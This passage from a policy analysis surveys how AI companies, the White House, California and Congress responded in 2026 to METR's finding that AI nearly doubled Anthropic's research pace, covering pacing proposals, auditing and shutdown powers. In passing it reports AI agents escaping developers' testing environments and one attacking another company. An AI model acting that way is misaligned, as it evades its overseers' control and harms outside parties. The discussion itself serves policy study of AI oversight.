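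Employees have some power because AI companies compete hard to hire them. Protests by OpenAI's staff had already led its president to withdraw a political donation. But speaking out is risky. In October three researchers said OpenAI had fired them and that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI answered that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information, AP reported. Whoever is right, staff who are unsure what they may say in public have a reason to stay silent.

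Some executives began to ask for restraint. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he hoped AI companies would slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. On the same holiday weekend, OpenAI published an account of how AI was speeding up its research, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", in words that Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote. Amodei proposed three steps:

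1. Companies let independent evaluators work inside them.
2. The industry coordinates how fast it develops frontier AI.
3. Governments cooperate on this worldwide.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the call to pace frontier AI development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejected it. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

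Zuckerberg's example partly supports him. If each company holds back models that fail its tests, they don't have to agree on a common speed. But his approach relies on every company testing honestly and accepting the delay when a rival is about to release. It also doesn't cover models that a company uses internally and never sells. Amodei's second and third steps would deal with those problems, but the companies were not offering to take them alone.

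Of the three steps, inside evaluators burden a company least, because it can keep working while they look, though they might expose something embarrassing. METR's review of Anthropic suggests they are worth having, because it produced evidence awkward for the company just before it sold shares to the public. METR's access began in mid-August, so Amodei's essay did not prompt it.

By November some Anthropic employees were asking whether the company should stop training better frontier models even if OpenAI did not. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* article by Jasmine Sun reporting that Amodei rejected the idea. He told staff that Anthropic could pace itself without harming its position, and urged them to stop listening to outside activists. The weekly briefing also quotes Mrinank Sharma, who used to lead a safeguards team at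 Anthropic and remembered colleagues describing themselves as "constantly sprinting". These accounts come from a few people, but they fit Anthropic's February policy, which made a pause depend on the company's lead over competitors.

### AI speeds up its own research

The calls to slow down came as AI was taking over more of the work of building AI. If this goes far enough, AI systems could design and build their successors without people, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company aimed to build an automated AI researcher safely.

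More code does not necessarily mean better models. On 5 November METR published a more direct measurement, based on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that figure uncertain.

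A company working at 1.9 times the old rate makes a year's worth of progress in a little over six months. The summer's pauses look short by comparison. If the company stopped completely for two weeks, it would still make as much progress in one year as it would have made in about 1.8 years at the old rate.

Acceleration can also lead companies to accept more risk in Fudenberg and Koh's race model. In the earlier example, two companies raced whenever the yearly risk of disaster was below 4%. If their top speed and the profit from using it both rose 1.9-fold while safety research continued at its old pace, they would race at any risk below about 11%. If AI speeds up safety research just as much, the gap between capability and safety will grow more slowly relative to capability, but racing will still be more profitable than before.

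METR's evidence has several weaknesses:

- It covers one company, and benchmarks measure well-specified tasks better than they measure original research.
- Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains. Rodriguez gives METR's wider range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times.
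- Employees using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These answers came from informal polls and interviews, and METR's earlier research had found that people are bad at judging this.

METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. But METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year.

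The result matters for Anthropic's remaining promises. The version of its policy that took effect in July sets a threshold, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research and AI is plausibly the reason. By then Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development closely. In August it did not believe it had reached the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

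Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's central estimate of the acceleration is just under two, but its baseline is the period before October 2025, when AI may already have been helping. The acceleration could be larger compared with a period before AI helped. Reasonable people can disagree about such a close call, but Anthropic both decides how its own policy applies and has to pay for the precautions.

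In November OpenAI published similar evidence about its own research, though Hashim and colleagues consider that evidence less alarming. So two months after their leaders had endorsed pacing, both companies were reporting that AI was speeding up their work. The companies could have withheld these reports, which are useful to anyone who wants to regulate that work.

### The White House keeps its course

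Even before the summer, the White House opposed state rules for frontier AI, including rules written by its own party. In February it told a Republican leader in Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later unseated a sitting senator with 69.5% of the primary vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Opposing the White House on the bill evidently did not prevent him from winning, though the result does not show that voters chose him because of it.

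After the incidents, President Trump rejected calls to slow AI development, posting that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He warned voters not to "kill the Golden Goose", his name for AI and data centres. On 29 September he and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits developers to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress.

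The accord is 308 words long and voluntary. It required little of the companies that signed it, and they face no legal penalty for breaking it. The White House did not directly answer AP's question about how the administration would monitor compliance. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute noted that companies had made more specific promises under President Biden, with guidelines for tests and transparency reports. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law".

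The government did create new bodies. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, adopted its charter on 15 October. That gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The force commissioned a risk report from the president's science advisers on three subjects:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure;
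- biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses;
- "model control and accountability".

Control was one of 30 headings in the 2025 Action Plan, so it is somewhat more prominent here. But the force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites through Bloomberg. It is building a system for companies to report breaches and other failures to the government. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate late reports, but did not say how they would respond to them.

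Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory body, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The financial industry has similar bodies that can discipline their members, but they work under a regulator with legal powers. Without such a regulator, an AI industry body would depend on the companies it was supposed to restrain.

Two other federal actions have more legal force. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into several AI companies over dangers to consumers. In November the Justice Department set up its own task force to target foreign agents, criminal groups and fraudsters. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes Todd Blanche, the attorney general, as promising that American innovators would continue to power development. A government that sees the danger mainly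 as misuse by outsiders has little reason to slow its own companies.

Rivalry with China remained the main argument for speed, but the US and Chinese governments began to talk. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The channel and the dialogue do not commit either country to a limit, but a working channel could prevent one side from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack.

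Members of Congress put at least as much effort into holding China back. In November they circulated bills to ban sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese buyers. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May, although none had shipped by then. Tighter controls could lengthen the American lead, but none of the chip bills would require American developers to use it for safety work.

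### California proposes a power to shut systems down

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in 2024 that included a "kill switch" for dangerous AI models. On 18 September 2026, after the incidents, he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the idea of a kill switch, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). Two months later he released recommendations that his administration had drawn up with four outside experts.

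Under these proposals, the state would set minimum safety standards, and independent organisations would test models throughout training, development and deployment. Developers would have to show that they can shut down a large model. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state could also cap the use of AI to design AI, which none of the companies had attempted in their own pauses.

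California's proposed emergency power would let officials halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. A developer could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the danger, and withdraw the order once it had passed. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the state has no such power now and the proposals need legislation.

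At a hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR said auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. To protect auditors' independence from this pressure, California's advisers suggested that the state license them and consider assigning them to companies, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports. Under the arrangement Amodei and Altman offered, the companies would still choose their auditors.

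California could enforce such a law against companies based there, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on it from January. He will face lobbying, and the federal task force that Trump created in 2025 could challenge the law in court. Newsom may also have had a political motive for changing his mind, because many people expect him to run for president. This suggests that at least some politicians now expect to gain from restraining AI companies, and it is no reason to dismiss the proposals.

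### Congress rewrites the FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill moved in the same direction. In June, its two sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft that would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July, days after news of the break-in, they introduced a narrower bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes it as a national framework based on risk. In a statement from Trahan's office, Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment that week as a reason for the bill.

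The July version covered developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. It still barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum and let stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she had not released the full text. Trahan also wanted disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, but Obernolte had not yet agreed to her changes.

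The July bill sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation would be about 0.5% of its daily revenue. A company could treat that as a cost of doing business. The stronger provision lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or deployment if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but the secretary serves a president who opposes slowing down.

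The midterm elections on 3 November improved the prospects for regulation. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure includes both voters who fear a loss of control and voters who object to data centres' electricity use. That month, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation.

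In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a stricter bill that would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) sees openings for bipartisan legislation, but warns that divided government makes its timing and scope uncertain. The Democratic majorities could not override a presidential veto without many Republican votes. In September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the July bill as pending in committee, and Trahan was still rewriting it at the start of December.

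### Did the incentives yield?

One can read these events as evidence that institutions respond when control visibly fails. OpenAI held back its largest training run and later gave up a product launch, although no law required either. Newsom and Trahan moved towards stricter rules within months. Hashim and Irwin say the incidents caused part of the trouble at Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC, by making it hard to defend blocking state laws without a federal standard to replace them.

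Critics can point out that the work itself changed little. The first pauses lasted weeks and affected only parts of the companies' research. Anthropic completed more training runs, and AI did a growing share of the research. Companies decided when to stop and resume, and the president's accord left them to monitor themselves. The stricter proposals might last longer, but none had become law.

The first reading fits the change in politics, and the second better fits the pace of development. But a short pause can still be appropriate. If OpenAI needed two weeks to repair its test environments, a two-week pause would have been right for that problem, and stopping for a year would have gained little. Two weeks would be too short only if the remaining danger justified more delay, and outsiders have no agreed way to measure that danger.

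The pauses also don't show how strongly the rewards for speed worked against caution. An agent that attacks another company exposes its developer to lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation, so stopping it can be the profitable choice, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A pause over a danger that customers could not see and no court could trace back to the company would be better evidence. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, because the model failed internal tests before its release, but OpenAI made that decision after a summer of bad publicity.

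No one can observe how companies with no rivals, investors or government customers would have responded if the same agents had escaped from them. They might have paused for much longer, or they might have repaired the tests and carried on just as quickly because their researchers wanted to see what the next model could do. The cases are also few and closely connected. The same handful of companies watched one another, and several decisions fell just before an election and a record share offering, so counting the cases as ten separate tests would overstate the evidence.

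### Preparing to pace without yet pacing

Some people who doubt that governments should slow AI down now still want them to be able to do so later. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued for this in August in response to the employees' letter. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that there is evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but they are less sure how much such automation will speed up capabilities or how dangerous it will be. They also worry that a frightened government might do something crude, such as banning new data centres.

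In their version of pacing, the government first defines thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crosses one, the government gives it incentives to move resources from the most dangerous research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. The company would not have to stop working, and customers might even get better service from the models they already have. Gan's calculations on who should give up computing power concern the same sort of choice about resources.

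To keep the cost of a mistake low, Fist and colleagues require each preparatory measure to pass five tests. It should:

- target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- be cheap, or useful anyway, if the feared risks never appear;
- avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that others could easily misuse.

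Their 23 measures include disclosure of how companies manage the risks of automated research, more expertise in government, and technology that would let countries check each other's compliance with an agreement. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China, partly to buy time. Aschenbrenner made the same argument, but their version includes the thresholds and incentives that the Action Plan lacked.

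The proposal's weakness is timing, because preparation can become an excuse for delay and a threshold is useful only if somebody sets it before a company passes it. Christiano has much the same concern but reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, because governments and companies need time to build the security and oversight that would let them slow development later. Fist and colleagues would reply that slowing down too early also has drawbacks, and that a badly designed slowdown could favour less careful developers.

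METR's November report weakens one of their reasons for waiting, which was uncertainty about how much automation would speed up AI development, but it does not settle how dangerous a doubling of the pace is. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Hashim and colleagues, objects to people who have given up on legislation because they expect self-improving AI too soon for laws to be passed. That leaves them trying to persuade companies to pace themselves, which she calls "a terrible plan". Hashim thinks a state could act faster than Congress, perhaps by limiting the share of computing power that a developer may use for research. California's legislature can take up new bills from 7 December.
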